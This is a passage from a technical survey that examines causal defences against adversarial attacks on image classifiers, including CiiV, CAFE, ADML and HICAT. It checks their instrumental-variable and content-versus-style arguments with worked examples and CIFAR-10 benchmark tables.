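| HICAT | 85.92% | 54.56% | 31.24% | 42.85% |

The rows with simpler weights are the kind of control that CausalAdv lacks. With the same weight for every image, HICAT is no better than DHAT. Choosing the weight separately for each image adds 1.6 points under AutoAttack and 2.4 on clean images, so the predicted score must contain some useful information, even if its name is inaccurate.

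Separating the object from the background more accurately also helps. By default, HICAT finds the object with Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions that most affect a classifier's output. Replacing these masks with ones from SAM, a dedicated segmentation model, raises the AutoAttack score to 56.10%. This fits the idea that background correlations matter, although SAM's masks also draw on its own training data. The default masks depend on a separate model too, a ResNet-18 that was already robust.

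HICAT has no causal graph showing where the labels came from. It treats the foreground as causal and the background as suspect. A cow's coat colour is part of the foreground, but it would be style if it only happened to correlate with the label.

### Comparison with the leading defences

As of April 2026, RobustBench ranks the adversarially trained network of Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10. A modified version of that network has the highest AutoAttack score in Bunzel's survey, 75.28%, but stronger attacks reduce its accuracy to 73.10%. The two numbers in each network's name below are its depth and width.

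| Defence | Network | Extra training images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalAdv-T | WRN-34-10 | none | 84.19% | 54.09% |
| HICAT | WRN-34-10 | none | 87.44% | 56.20% |
| HICAT | WRN-70-16 | 200,000 synthetic | 91.08% | 62.17% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The leading defence does not use the distinction between content and style. It beats CausalAdv-T by almost 20 points, but with a much larger network and far more data, so this is not a fair test of the methods. The comparison does show that the gains from causal training terms are small compared with those from scale.

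Luo and colleagues report that HICAT, with 200,000 synthetic images and 100 passes through the data, almost equals the 62.20% that an earlier method reached with 100 million images and 2,000 passes. If this holds up, HICAT uses data very efficiently. Its gains could add to those from more synthetic data, but nobody has shown that it still helps at the scale of the leading model. On CIFAR-100, HICAT reaches 36.20% with 50,000 synthetic images, while the top-ranked model on RobustBench reaches 42.67% with 50 million.

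### Invariance to augmentations

Training can also target style without attacking pixels. *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues, 2020) introduced ReLIC, which learns a representation from unlabelled images. ReLIC assumes the same relation between content, style and label as CausalAdv, and it treats augmentations such as crops and colour changes as interventions on style.

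Since there are no labels, the network learns to recognise which image an augmented copy came from. For a copy of image i, it assigns a probability p_a(j | i) to each image j, based on how similar their representations are under a pair of augmentations a. In simplified form, the loss for two such pairs, a and b, is

$$-\log p_a(i\mid i)-\log p_b(i\mid i)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_a(\cdot\mid i)\,\Vert\,p_b(\cdot\mid i)\big)$$

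The logarithms are the usual contrastive loss. ReLIC adds the KL penalty, weighted by α, which compares the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose that image i shows a dog, and the other candidates are another dog and a car. Under one pair of augmentations, the network gives image i a probability of 0.70, the other dog 0.25 and the car 0.05. Under another pair, it gives image i 0.70, the other dog 0.05 and the car 0.25. The contrastive loss is the same, but the KL penalty is 0.32, because a change of style has made the dog look more like a car to the network. *Pushing the limits of self-supervised ResNets* (2022), which presents a later version of ReLIC, likewise describes the penalty as keeping an image's similarities to other images the same across augmentations.

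Mitrovic and colleagues compared ReLIC with SimCLR, a contrastive method that uses the same augmentations without such a penalty, and with an ordinary network trained on labels. The last three columns are error scores, so lower is better.

| Method | Accuracy, ImageNet | Error, all corruptions | Error, Gaussian noise | Error, drawings and other renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels | – | 76.7 | 80.0 | 63.9 |
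| SimCLR | 69.3% | 87.5 | 79.4 | 81.7 |
| ReLIC | 70.3% | 76.4 | 67.8 | 77.4 |

The Gaussian noise result is the most interesting, because noise was not among the augmentations. Requiring invariance to some style changes evidently made the network less sensitive to another. But the ordinary network did much better than ReLIC on drawings, so ReLIC's representation is not robust to style changes in general.

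Mitrovic and colleagues did not test norm-bounded attacks. Their penalty, like other methods that train on augmented images, constrains the network only in the directions the augmentations cover.

### The right penalty depends on causal direction

ReLIC assumes that style is independent of content, so it uses the same penalty for every dataset. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) allows style and content to be correlated and shows that the right penalty then depends on how the data arose.

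Let Z be the information that should not affect a prediction, and let X(z) be the input we would have seen if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′. For example, if Z is a film's genre, a model that predicts star ratings from reviews should give the same rating if the reviewer had written with the same enthusiasm about a film of another genre.

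We rarely have both versions of a review, so nobody can check this directly. Veitch and colleagues prove that a counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy a condition that ordinary data can test:

| How the data arose | What must hold |
|---|---|
| The label causes the input | f(X) is independent of Z given Y |
| The input causes the label, and Z and Y may share a confounder | f(X) is independent of Z |
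| The input causes the label, and selection links Z and Y | f(X) is independent of Z given Y |

Selection means that an example's chance of entering the dataset depends on both Z and Y, as when a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. The last row also requires that there is no confounder and the association is "purely spurious", which means that once we know Z and the part of the input that Z doesn't affect, the rest of the input provides no more information about the label.

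The faint mark shows why the difference matters. Suppose the label causes the content, so that C = Y, and the mark S plays the role of Z. A classifier that uses only C is always right. Its prediction is fixed given Y, so it satisfies the condition in the first row. But it predicts +1 for 90% of images with S = +1 and only 10% of those with S = −1, so its predictions are not independent of S overall. A penalty that enforced overall independence would rule out this perfect classifier. The best classifier that satisfied it would be right only 60% of the time, even if it could randomize its predictions.

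An invented example leads to the opposite conclusion. Readers mark a review as helpful if it is well written or if the product is a book. All reviews of books are positive and all others are negative, and half of each kind are well written. We want to predict helpfulness (Y) without using sentiment (Z), and the predictor f detects good writing. Overall, f is independent of Z. Among the helpful reviews, however, every negative one is well written, compared with only half of the positive ones, because helpfulness is a collider of good writing and product type. A penalty that conditioned on Y would therefore penalize the right predictor.

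Veitch and colleagues turn either condition into a penalty using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is zero only when two distributions are equal. The *marginal* penalty compares the model's outputs for the two values of Z. The *conditional* penalty makes the same comparison within each class. Both require data that include Z or a good substitute for it.

They tested the penalties by fine-tuning BERT, a language model, on several tasks:

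- **Artificial suffixes.** They attached one of two suffixes to common words such as "the" in Amazon reviews, so that the suffix was correlated with the rating. The reviewer's rating causes the text, so the conditional penalty should work better. When they swapped the suffixes, it let 1.4% of predictions change, compared with 2.8% for the best marginal penalty.
- **Sentiment in real reviews.** One task was to predict whether readers found a review helpful, where the text causes the label. The other was to predict whether the product was clothing, where the label causes the text. In both, the matching penalty made the model less sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives. On the clothing task, the marginal penalty made it more sensitive.
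- **Contradictions.** In a dataset of sentence pairs, words such as "not" are much more common when the sentences contradict each other. The annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label, so the label again causes the text. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing group of examples, while the marginal penalty didn't help.

The penalties also helped when the correlation between sentiment and label changed at test time. Without a penalty, the model for helpfulness did worse than chance when the correlation reversed.

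These experiments test the causal theory more stringently than a single robustness score could, because the causal direction predicted which penalty would work on each task. If the penalties were acting only as generic regularisers, either might have helped on every task. However, the experiments used deliberate changes to words and did not test small changes to pixels.

Veitch and colleagues stress that even the right condition does not guarantee invariance, because it concerns distributions and not individual inputs. Suppose C and S are independent fair coins with values +1 and −1, and f = C·S. The prediction is +1 half the time for either value of S, so f is independent of S. Yet flipping S while keeping C fixed reverses every prediction. If C were the label, the training loss would exclude this extreme case, but a milder dependence on S could remain.

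Their causal graphs assume that no common cause links Z to the part of the input that Z doesn't affect, which they acknowledge leaves out a common situation. Photographs of cows violate this assumption, because cows and pastures appear together. The marginal penalty would penalise even a classifier that used only the cow, because that classifier would still predict "cow" more often for pictures with grass. The table might seem to call for this penalty if annotators labelled the photographs, because the image then causes the label. With reliable annotators, the conditional penalty would not penalise the classifier, because the classifier would give the same answer for every photograph labelled "cow", whatever the background.

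## Defences built on instrumental variables and related estimators

The penalties of Veitch and colleagues require data that record the style, or a good substitute for it, and nobody has such a record for the faint patterns that attacks exploit. Economists have a similar problem when they cannot observe a confounder, and one solution is to use an instrumental variable. Several defences borrow this idea or a related one, and the CausalDiff paper by Zhang and colleagues cites four of them as earlier work. These defences improve robustness, but it is doubtful that they do so by removing confounding.

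### Estimating an effect without observing the confounder

Suppose that c, r and b are independent variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and that

$$x = c + r + b, \qquad y = x + 2c$$

If someone raises x by 1 and leaves c alone, y rises by 1, so the true slope is 1. But c is a confounder, because it affects both x and y. An ordinary regression of y on x gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)} = \frac{3+2}{3} = \frac53$$

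This estimate is too high because a large x usually comes with a large c, which raises y separately. More data would not correct the error.

The variable r can serve as an instrument because it meets three conditions. It affects x (relevance), it is independent of c (independence), and it affects y only through x (exclusion). Any association between r and y must therefore come from the effect of x, and

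$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,y)}{\mathrm{Cov}(r,x)} = \frac11 = 1$$

This recovers the true slope without any measurement of c.

*Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (Kim, Lee and Ro, 2023) gives a classic example of an instrumental variable, from the economist David Card's study of how education affects earnings. Ability and family background affect both. Card's instrument was how close people lived to a college, which affects how much education they get but presumably doesn't affect their earnings directly. This has to be assumed because data alone can rarely confirm independence and exclusion.

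The true slope predicts worse than the regression slope on ordinary data, with a mean squared error of 4 compared with 2.67. If someone instead sets x at random, with the same variance as before, the true slope's error stays at 4 and the regression slope's rises to 5.33. This resembles the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, which helps explain why instruments appeal to people who design defences.

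### Random masks as an instrument

Tang and colleagues call their defence CiiV, for "causal intervention by instrumental variable". In their graph, a confounder affects both the image and Y, and a random mask on the image is the instrument. Because the mask is random, it is independent of any confounder. It imitates the human retina, which has more receptors near its centre. Each mask has one of nine centres, and pixels further from that centre are more likely to disappear. CiiV also changes the image's exposure by random amounts.

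In a linear model, one could compare the same image under two masks. The confounder adds the same amount to both outputs, so subtracting one output from the other removes it. Tang and colleagues expected this subtraction to be hard to train with, and they made a further assumption instead. Let α_r be the share of the image that mask r leaves visible. They assume that the output for the masked image x_r is roughly

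$$Y(x_r) \approx \alpha_r D + u$$

where D is the causal effect of the full image and u is the confounding effect. For two masks i and j, training then penalises

$$\lVert \alpha_j\, Y(x_i) - \alpha_i\, Y(x_j)\rVert = |\alpha_j-\alpha_i|\,\lVert u\rVert$$

Suppose the masks show 50% and 25% of the image, D is 8 and u is 2. The outputs are 6 and 4, and the penalty is |0.25 × 6 − 0.5 × 4| = 0.5. If u were 0, the outputs would be 4 and 2, and the penalty would be 0. In practice, CiiV applies the penalty to the network's internal features and adds it to the cross-entropy loss.

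The method depends on this linear-response assumption, which could easily be backwards. Tang and colleagues give vertical edges as a confounding pattern for the digit 1. A mask that hides half the image hides about half of the edges, so the edge count is proportional to the visible area and incurs no penalty. Shape may behave differently, since a 7 with half its pixels missing is often still clearly a 7. A network whose output stayed at 8 under both masks would incur a penalty of 2.

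Tang and colleagues argue that confounding patterns are small and local, so a mask either captures one or misses it. This is plausible for an isolated patch, but not for a texture that covers the whole image. They accept that their assumption excludes larger confounders, such as a keyboard that usually appears beside a monitor, but point out that a norm-bounded attack cannot add a keyboard.

A toy dataset of shapes and coloured blocks provides some direct evidence for CiiV. Attacks on a network trained with CiiV mostly changed the shapes instead of the colours. The attack budget was 128/255, sixteen times the usual one, and the comparison relied on looking at the pictures.

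### How robust is CiiV?

Tang and colleagues tested CiiV on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

| Defence | Clean | AutoAttack ℓ∞ | AutoAttack ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.42% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Randomised smoothing | 83.44% | 40.10% | 75.02% |
| Adversarial training | 83.94% | 43.18% | 55.46% |
| CiiV | 86.89% | 43.23% | 82.48% |
| CiiV with adversarial training | 81.35% | 54.21% | 78.97% |

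CiiV never trains on adversarial examples, but it matches adversarial training against the ℓ∞ attack, beats it on clean images, and does far better against the ℓ2 attack. However, the adversarial-training baseline is rather weak. Lee, Kim and Ro (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerability through Causal Parameter Estimation by Adversarial Double Machine Learning*, reached 49.5% with the same kind of network, dataset and budget. On mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes of small photographs, CiiV scored 8.73% under the ℓ∞ attack, lower than the 13.52% for adversarial training.

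Randomised smoothing uses no instrument, yet it comes within about three points of CiiV against the ℓ∞ attack. Randomness may therefore account for much of CiiV's robustness.

An experiment on CIFAR-100 separates the effect of the penalty from that of the random changes to the image. With the random changes alone, the network scored 18.32% under the ℓ∞ attack, about the same as randomised smoothing (18.50%). Adding the penalty raised this to 23.05% but lowered clean accuracy from 61.88% to 58.88%. The penalty improves robustness here, but this doesn't show that the linear-response assumption is right. A better test of that assumption would keep the penalty and set every α to 1, so that the network only had to give similar outputs under different masks.

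The results also depend heavily on how much randomness remains at test time. By default, CiiV averages three randomly exposed copies of each image.

| Exposures averaged | Clean | AutoAttack ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.44% | 57.25% |
| 2 | 85.84% | 48.36% |
| 3 (default) | 86.89% | 43.23% |
| 4 | 87.71% | 40.14% |
| 5 | 88.29% | 37.87% |

Tang and colleagues think that stronger distortion suppresses more of the confounding patterns. But randomness can also make a defence look more robust than it is, as with diffusion-based defences, if the attacker does not average gradients over many random draws. Tang and colleagues ran long PGD attacks and several gradient-free attacks, but they do not report an attack that averages gradients over random draws. The scores may therefore be too high, especially the 57.25%.

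Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, retested CiiV on CIFAR-10. With a WideResNet-34-10 network, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 34.20%, lower than the 38.24% that Tang and colleagues had reported for that network. Clean accuracy was higher in the new run, at 92.05% instead of 87.25%, so different settings might explain the gap. Hua and colleagues were also proposing a rival method, so their test was not neutral.

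### Is there any confounding to remove?

A more basic objection concerns what Y stands for. Tang and colleagues describe Y as the network's prediction, written Ŷ here. A network computes its prediction from the image X and perhaps some independent randomness ν, so Ŷ = h(X, ν) and

$$P(\hat Y \mid do(X{=}x)) = P(h(x,\nu)) = P(\hat Y \mid X{=}x)$$

Predictions are therefore not confounded. A confounder may have shaped the training data and, through them, the function h, but after training it can affect a prediction only by changing the image. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) draws the same distinction for explaining a model's output. It states that an algorithm's inputs cause its output, even if the attribute it predicts causes those inputs in the outside world.

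The linear example shows what happens if one uses an instrument anyway. Suppose a model has learned the confounded slope and predicts ŷ = 5x/3. Applying the instrument to its predictions gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,\hat y)}{\mathrm{Cov}(r,x)} = \frac53$$

This is the correct effect of x on the prediction. However, the instrument has measured the model's slope rather than the real-world slope, so the mistake the model learned remains.

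Confounding can return if we ask about the effect of only part of the input. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, a model has two binary inputs that are always equal in the data, and it outputs the first one. The second input therefore predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect. Likewise, a researcher can test whether a cow classifier uses the grass by changing the grass and leaving the cow alone. This needs no instrument, since the researcher controls every pixel.

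Suppose instead that Y is the true label. Confounding is then possible, although not between the whole image and a label that annotators assigned by looking at it. But the mask no longer works as an instrument. CiiV masks a photograph after someone has labelled it, and the label stays the same. The covariance between mask and label is 0, so the textbook estimator gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,y)}{\mathrm{Cov}(r,x)} = 0$$

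Taken literally, this would mean that the image has no effect on the label. CiiV avoids this absurd result only because it measures how the mask changes the network's output, which brings back the problem with predictions. Tang and colleagues do not discuss this dilemma.

### What random changes to an image can achieve

Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, study this situation in general. If an augmentation doesn't affect the outcome, its random settings can meet the three usual conditions for an instrument. But they fail a fourth condition, usually taken for granted, that the instrument must carry information about the outcome. Akbar and colleagues call such variables "IV-like". With several input variables, there are then many solutions, including both an effect of zero and the true effect.

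Consider a model with two inputs, a content variable x₁ and a style variable x₂:

$$x_2 = c + b, \qquad y = x_1 + 2c$$

Again, x₁, c and b are independent with variance 1. The true effects of x₁ and x₂ on y are 1 and 0. Ordinary regression gives slopes of 1 and 1, because x₂ partly reveals c. If we add random noise with variance 2 to x₂, leave y unchanged, and use the noise as an instrument, we learn that the slope on x₂ is 0 but nothing about the slope on x₁.

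To fill the gap, Akbar and colleagues add the ordinary prediction loss, with a weight α, to the loss used for instrumental variables. These are the results for the example:

| Method | Slope on content x₁ | Slope on style x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 1 | 1 |
| Regression on augmented data | 1 | 1/2 |
| Instrument alone | anything | 0 |
| Combined loss, α = 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| True effect | 1 | 0 |

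In this case, the combined loss has the same effect as doubling the variance of the noise. Akbar and colleagues prove that, for linear models with normally distributed variables, the combined loss protects against the worst augmentation within a certain range. They also prove that plain augmentation never increases the confounding error in such models. It reduces the error only if it changes features that are spuriously correlated with the outcome, so adding noise to an irrelevant third variable would not help here.

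They tested this on a real device in which a webcam records a tiny image and a light sensor produces the voltage to be predicted. A hidden variable controls two lights, one shining on the webcam and the other on the sensor. Augmentation improved on ordinary regression, and the combined loss did better still. The confounding in this device is real because the second light affects the voltage directly, whereas a hidden variable can affect a network's prediction only through the image.

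This suggests a simpler explanation of CiiV. Its masks and exposure changes disturb faint local patterns, and its training makes the network less sensitive to whatever they disturb. This training can reduce the network's reliance on style even if it doesn't estimate a causal effect. But the masks disturb shapes too, so the benefit depends on whether they affect style more than content.

Hua and colleagues apply the idea inside the network. Their method, CausalIB, builds on the information bottleneck, which trains a network to compress its input and keep only what helps predict the label. They treat style as the confounder and use random noise in a layer of internal features as the instrument. They calculate how much the output changes per unit of noise and penalise differences in this ratio between draws of the noise. The ratio is again a slope of the network's own output, so the penalty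 makes the network respond more evenly to noise, whether or not anything is confounded.

On MNIST, under 20 steps of PGD with perturbations of up to 50/255, compression alone gave 38.98% accuracy, the noise penalty alone gave 16.88%, and the two together gave 53.71%. On CIFAR-10, the full method scored 35.89% under PGD, far below the 61.20% for adversarial training. Hua and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and also that a linear causal model may not describe a highly nonlinear network.

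### CAFE

Instrumental variables also work with nonlinear models. In the first example, let h be a candidate slope and let g be any function of the instrument. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-hx)\,g(r)\big] = (1-h)\,\mathbb{E}\big[r\,g(r)\big]$$

This expression is 0 for every test function g only if h is 1. One can therefore find the true slope through a game in which one player chooses h to make the expression small and the other chooses g to make it large. Both h and g can be neural networks.

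CAFE, short for "causal features", is a defence by Kim and colleagues that plays a version of this game inside an adversarially trained network. Let F be the network's internal features for a natural image and F_adv its features for the attacked copy. The instrument is the difference between them:

$$Z = F_{\mathrm{adv}} - F$$

The treatment is F_adv. Kim and colleagues want to estimate a set of "causal features" that lead to the correct class even under attack. Nobody can observe these features, so they use the class label as a substitute. They train the feature estimator h to find a change to F that makes the rest of the network predict the correct class, and the test function g to find changes that make this as hard as possible.

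Kim and colleagues check the three conditions for an instrument, but only relevance holds. The instrument Z correlates with F_adv at 0.7 to 0.9, which is unsurprising because F_adv is the sum of F and Z.

To argue that Z is independent of the confounders, they point out that an adversarially trained network still classifies some attacked images correctly (46.5% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10). That accuracy is irrelevant to whether Z is independent. The attack computes its perturbation from the image and the label, so anything that affects either can affect Z.

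To test exclusion, they feed Z alone into the rest of the network, find an accuracy of 0.0%, and conclude that Z contains no helpful information about the class. But on CIFAR-10, a prediction unrelated to the correct class would be right about 10% of the time. An accuracy of 0.0% means that Z is strongly related to the correct class, because the prediction made from Z is never that class.

Their main evidence that the features are causal is that the network classifies F + h(Z) much more accurately than F_adv. But F already contains the features of the clean image, so if h(Z) were 0, the ResNet-18's accuracy would equal its clean accuracy, 82.0%. Their comparison does not include F on its own, so it is hard to tell what h contributes.

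A deployed classifier cannot use h, because it sees an attacked image without the clean original. Kim and colleagues therefore transfer the features to the network during training. For each training image, they look for a small perturbation that makes the network's predictions match those from F + h(Z). An extra penalty then pulls the predictions for attacked images towards these targets. This resembles training with inverse adversarial examples, which uses no instrument and is the method HICAT builds on.

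### Adversarial double machine learning

Double machine learning handles confounders that researchers can observe but that are too complicated for a simple correction. Suppose we can measure c in the first example. Predicting x from c leaves a remainder of r + b. The best prediction of y from c is 3c, which also leaves r + b. Regressing one remainder on the other gives the true slope of 1.

With real data, machine-learning models make the two predictions. A flexible model can memorise its training data, which makes the remainders misleadingly small. Researchers therefore fit the models on one half of the data, estimate the slope on the other half, and then swap the halves.

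In adversarial double machine learning (ADML), Lee and colleagues treat the clean image x as the observed confounder, the perturbation t as the treatment and the class as the outcome. They start from the model

$$y = f(x) + \theta t + u, \qquad t = g(x) + v$$

The estimand is θ, the effect of the perturbation. The main assumptions are that the error u averages 0 for any given image and perturbation, and that v averages 0 for any given image. Lee and colleagues count only perturbations that change the network's answer to a wrong one. They expand the network's output f(x + t) as a Taylor series, which turns θ into a set of derivatives of the network, and arrive at the estimate

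$$\hat\theta = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{1}{p(t\mid x)}-1\right)\frac{\partial f(x+t)}{\partial t}\right]$$

Here p(t | x) is the probability of the perturbation given the image. This probability is unknown, so the method uses the network's confidence in the wrong class instead.

The estimate is a weighted version of the input gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as the image changes. Earlier work had already linked large input gradients to vulnerability, as Lee and colleagues note. Causal estimation adds little here, because anyone with the network can compute f(x + t) − f(x) exactly for any perturbation.

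Shrinking the gradient directly would be expensive, so Lee and colleagues approximate it with the objective

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac1p-1\right)\mathrm{CE}(f(x+t),y)\right] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y)\big]$$

where p is the confidence in the wrong class and CE is cross-entropy. This is adversarial training with different weights, plus a term for clean images. If the network gives the wrong class a probability of 20%, the image's weight is 4. At 50% the weight is 1, and at 90% it is only 0.11. Training therefore concentrates on images that the attack only just pushes into the wrong class. ADML adds this objective to an existing defence and trains an already robust network for ten more passes through the data.

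The next table shows accuracy under AutoAttack with CAFE and ADML for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. MART is a variant of adversarial training that focuses on misclassified images, and AWP also perturbs the network's weights during training.

| Base defence | Kim and colleagues, without CAFE | With CAFE | Lee and colleagues, without ADML | With ADML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
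| Adversarial training | 43.0% | 46.2% | 49.5% | 55.6% |
| TRADES | 46.1% | 46.7% | 50.7% | 55.9% |
| MART | 45.5% | 46.2% | 50.8% | 56.2% |
| AWP | 46.9% | 47.8% | 54.0% | 59.7% |

CAFE adds 3.2 points to standard adversarial training and less than one point to each of the other methods. The same three researchers wrote both papers in the same year, but the papers' baselines for standard adversarial training differ by 6.5 points, twice CAFE's largest gain in the table. Lee and colleagues stopped training early to limit overfitting, which may explain part of the difference. Better tuning of the baseline could matter more than the causal features.

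ADML's gains of 5 to 6 points are much larger, and they persist in stronger networks. A WideResNet-28-10 trained on synthetic images improved from 64.0% to 70.5%. However, the benefit appears larger than it is under weaker attacks. With ADML, the ResNet-18 scored 60.8% under PGD and 55.6% under AutoAttack, a gap of 5.2 points, compared with 2.4 points for adversarial training alone. Lee and colleagues do not report an attack designed against ADML in their main results.

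Without data splitting, the ResNet-18's AutoAttack score drops from 55.6% to 51.0%, so the split accounts for most of the gain. It is not clear why. In double machine learning, the split keeps the data used to fit the models separate from the data used to estimate the slope. ADML splits each batch in half, but the same network learns from both halves in the same step, so the split does not provide the separation that the theory requires. Perhaps it helps just by changing the balance between the two parts of the loss.

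Lee and colleagues also measured the size of θ̂ under ADML relative to its size under adversarial training. For the ResNet-18, it was 67% as large on CIFAR-10 and 6.5% as large on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose by similar amounts, 6.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.8 points on Tiny-ImageNet. We might expect a much larger gain on Tiny-ImageNet if θ̂ measured the cause of the vulnerability. The comparison is rough because the budgets and training methods differed between the datasets, but it gives little reason to think that the gains came from reducing θ̂.

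## Does the causal account predict more than the correlational one?

Defences motivated by causal models often improve robustness a little, but those gains rarely show that the causal explanation is right. The causal account predicts more than the correlational one only if, before anyone sees the data, the two predict different values for some measurable outcome.

They do not differ about the faint mark in the earlier examples. The mark is a style variable and also a useful, non-robust feature, so both accounts imply that attackers will exploit it. To separate the accounts, we need cases such as a style variable that is too bold for the attacker to change, or a vulnerable classifier with no style variable to blame. No paper lists such cases, but the claims made for the two accounts imply at least five:

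| What to measure | Causal account | Correlational account |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on backgrounds after adversarial training | Falls | Can rise, because backgrounds are hard to change |
| How well a network separates content from style | Goes with robustness | No prediction |
| Attacks when no style variable correlates with the label | Fail | Succeed if any useful feature is brittle |
| Whether other training methods can use what attacks change | They can, because style is a real factor of the image | No prediction |
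| Accuracy when the data come from a new source | Depends on the causal graph | No prediction |

### Adversarial training and backgrounds

If adversarial examples come from reliance on style, a network that resists them should rely on style less. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found that such networks often rely on style more.

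They first studied a linear model in which only "core" features determine the outcome and "spurious" features merely correlate with them. For a model with weights θ, they proved that adversarial training minimises

$$\Big(1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}\Big)\sigma^2+\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sigma+\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q\Big)^2$$

where σ² is the mean squared error on clean data and ε‖θ‖_q is the furthest an attacker can move the prediction. The norm of θ depends on the attack. It is the largest weight for an ℓ1 attack, the ordinary length for ℓ2, and the sum of the absolute weights for ℓ∞. Training can therefore lower the loss by choosing weights with a smaller norm, even if they rely on spurious features.

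Suppose a core feature and a spurious one are always equal. Any two weights on them that add up to 1 then give the same predictions on clean data, but not the same protection against an attacker. The table shows how far an attacker can move the prediction, as a multiple of ε. In the last row, the spurious feature is three times as large as the core one, so a weight of ⅓ on the spurious feature alone is enough to give the same clean predictions.

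| Weight on core, weight on spurious | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ½, ½ | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 0, ⅓ (larger spurious feature) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Sharing the weight between the two features forces an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker to spread the budget, but does not help against an ℓ∞ attacker, who can change every feature by ε at once. Against that attacker, a spurious feature helps only if it is larger than the core feature.

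Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten trained against ℓ2 attacks and ten against ℓ∞ attacks. In one test, they pasted objects onto new backgrounds, taken either from the object's own class or from a random class. Nine of the ℓ2 networks but only five of the ℓ∞ networks lost more accuracy from random backgrounds than ordinary networks did. A ResNet-50 trained at an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, a dataset that places land and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds, mismatched backgrounds hurt all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ℓ∞ networks more than they hurt ordinary networks.

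Adversarially trained networks are less accurate in general, so the comparison has to allow for their lower accuracy. Blur and noise, which affect object and background alike, reduced their accuracy roughly in proportion to their accuracy on normal images. Photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings reduced it by more than that proportion.

The stronger effect under ℓ2 training matches the theory. The mixed ℓ∞ results are harder to interpret because, under the theory, they depend on the relative size of the spurious features, which nobody measured in these photographs.

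In another experiment, they tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly red for five classes and slightly green for the other five, with some exceptions, and trained ordinary networks on them. The tint is pure style. Yet the more closely it matched the label, the more accurate the networks were under attack, provided the test images were tinted the same way. The gain in accuracy under attack was up to four times the gain on clean images.

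Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the features they studied may differ from the ones other researchers blame for adversarial examples, so a defender of the causal account could fall back on the more modest claim about faint style. But such style is already non-robust by Ilyas and colleagues' definition, so the two accounts would no longer differ on this question.

### When perturbations reduce reliance on style

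Adversarial training can reduce reliance on spurious features as well as increase it. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) work out when it reduces it. In their model, a core feature matches the label, apart from noise, and a spurious feature matches it with probability ζ. They train a linear classifier, perturb the training data against it, and train a second classifier on the perturbed data. They test both on data in which the spurious feature matches the label only half the time.

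They found that ℓ2 perturbations did not reliably help, but ℓ∞ perturbations could if the spurious correlation was moderate or the core feature was easier to read than the spurious one.

A classifier fitted by least squares, which is simpler than the one they analyse, shows why. Let the core and spurious features have average sizes μ_c and μ_s and noise of standard deviation 1, and let r = 2ζ − 1. If the perturbation moves them against the label by e_c and e_s, the ratio of the new classifier's weights is

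$$\frac{w_s}{w_c}=\frac{r\mu_s-e_s}{(\mu_c-e_c)\,\big(1+\mu_s^2(1-r^2)\big)}$$

An ℓ∞ attack moves both features by the same amount. A small one lowers the ratio, and with it the reliance on the spurious feature, exactly when rμ_s is smaller than μ_c. Suppose the spurious feature has size μ_s = 2 and the core feature has size μ_c = 1. Reliance on the spurious feature then rises if it matches the label 95% of the time (rμ_s = 1.8) and falls if it matches 70% of the time (rμ_s = 0.8). An ℓ2 attack moves each feature in proportion to its weight, and in this model a small one always raises the ratio.

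Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they perturbed the data at every training step, as normal adversarial training does. But their experiments used artificial data with two features, and they note that in real images it is hard to measure how easy a feature is to read.

The formula contains no causal information, so someone who knew the sizes and correlations could calculate how the weights would change without knowing which feature was causal. They would need the causal graph to know whether the change was harmful, because that depends on which correlation might later stop holding.

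### Does separating content from style go with robustness?

The correlational account makes no prediction here, so a clear positive result would favour the causal one. Ness, Marijan and Bose (2023), in *Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness*, looked for this relationship in four causal methods, each trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The methods were Deep CAMA, CausalAdv, CaaM (which divides the image using attention) and DICE (which masks the pixels most important to another classifier).

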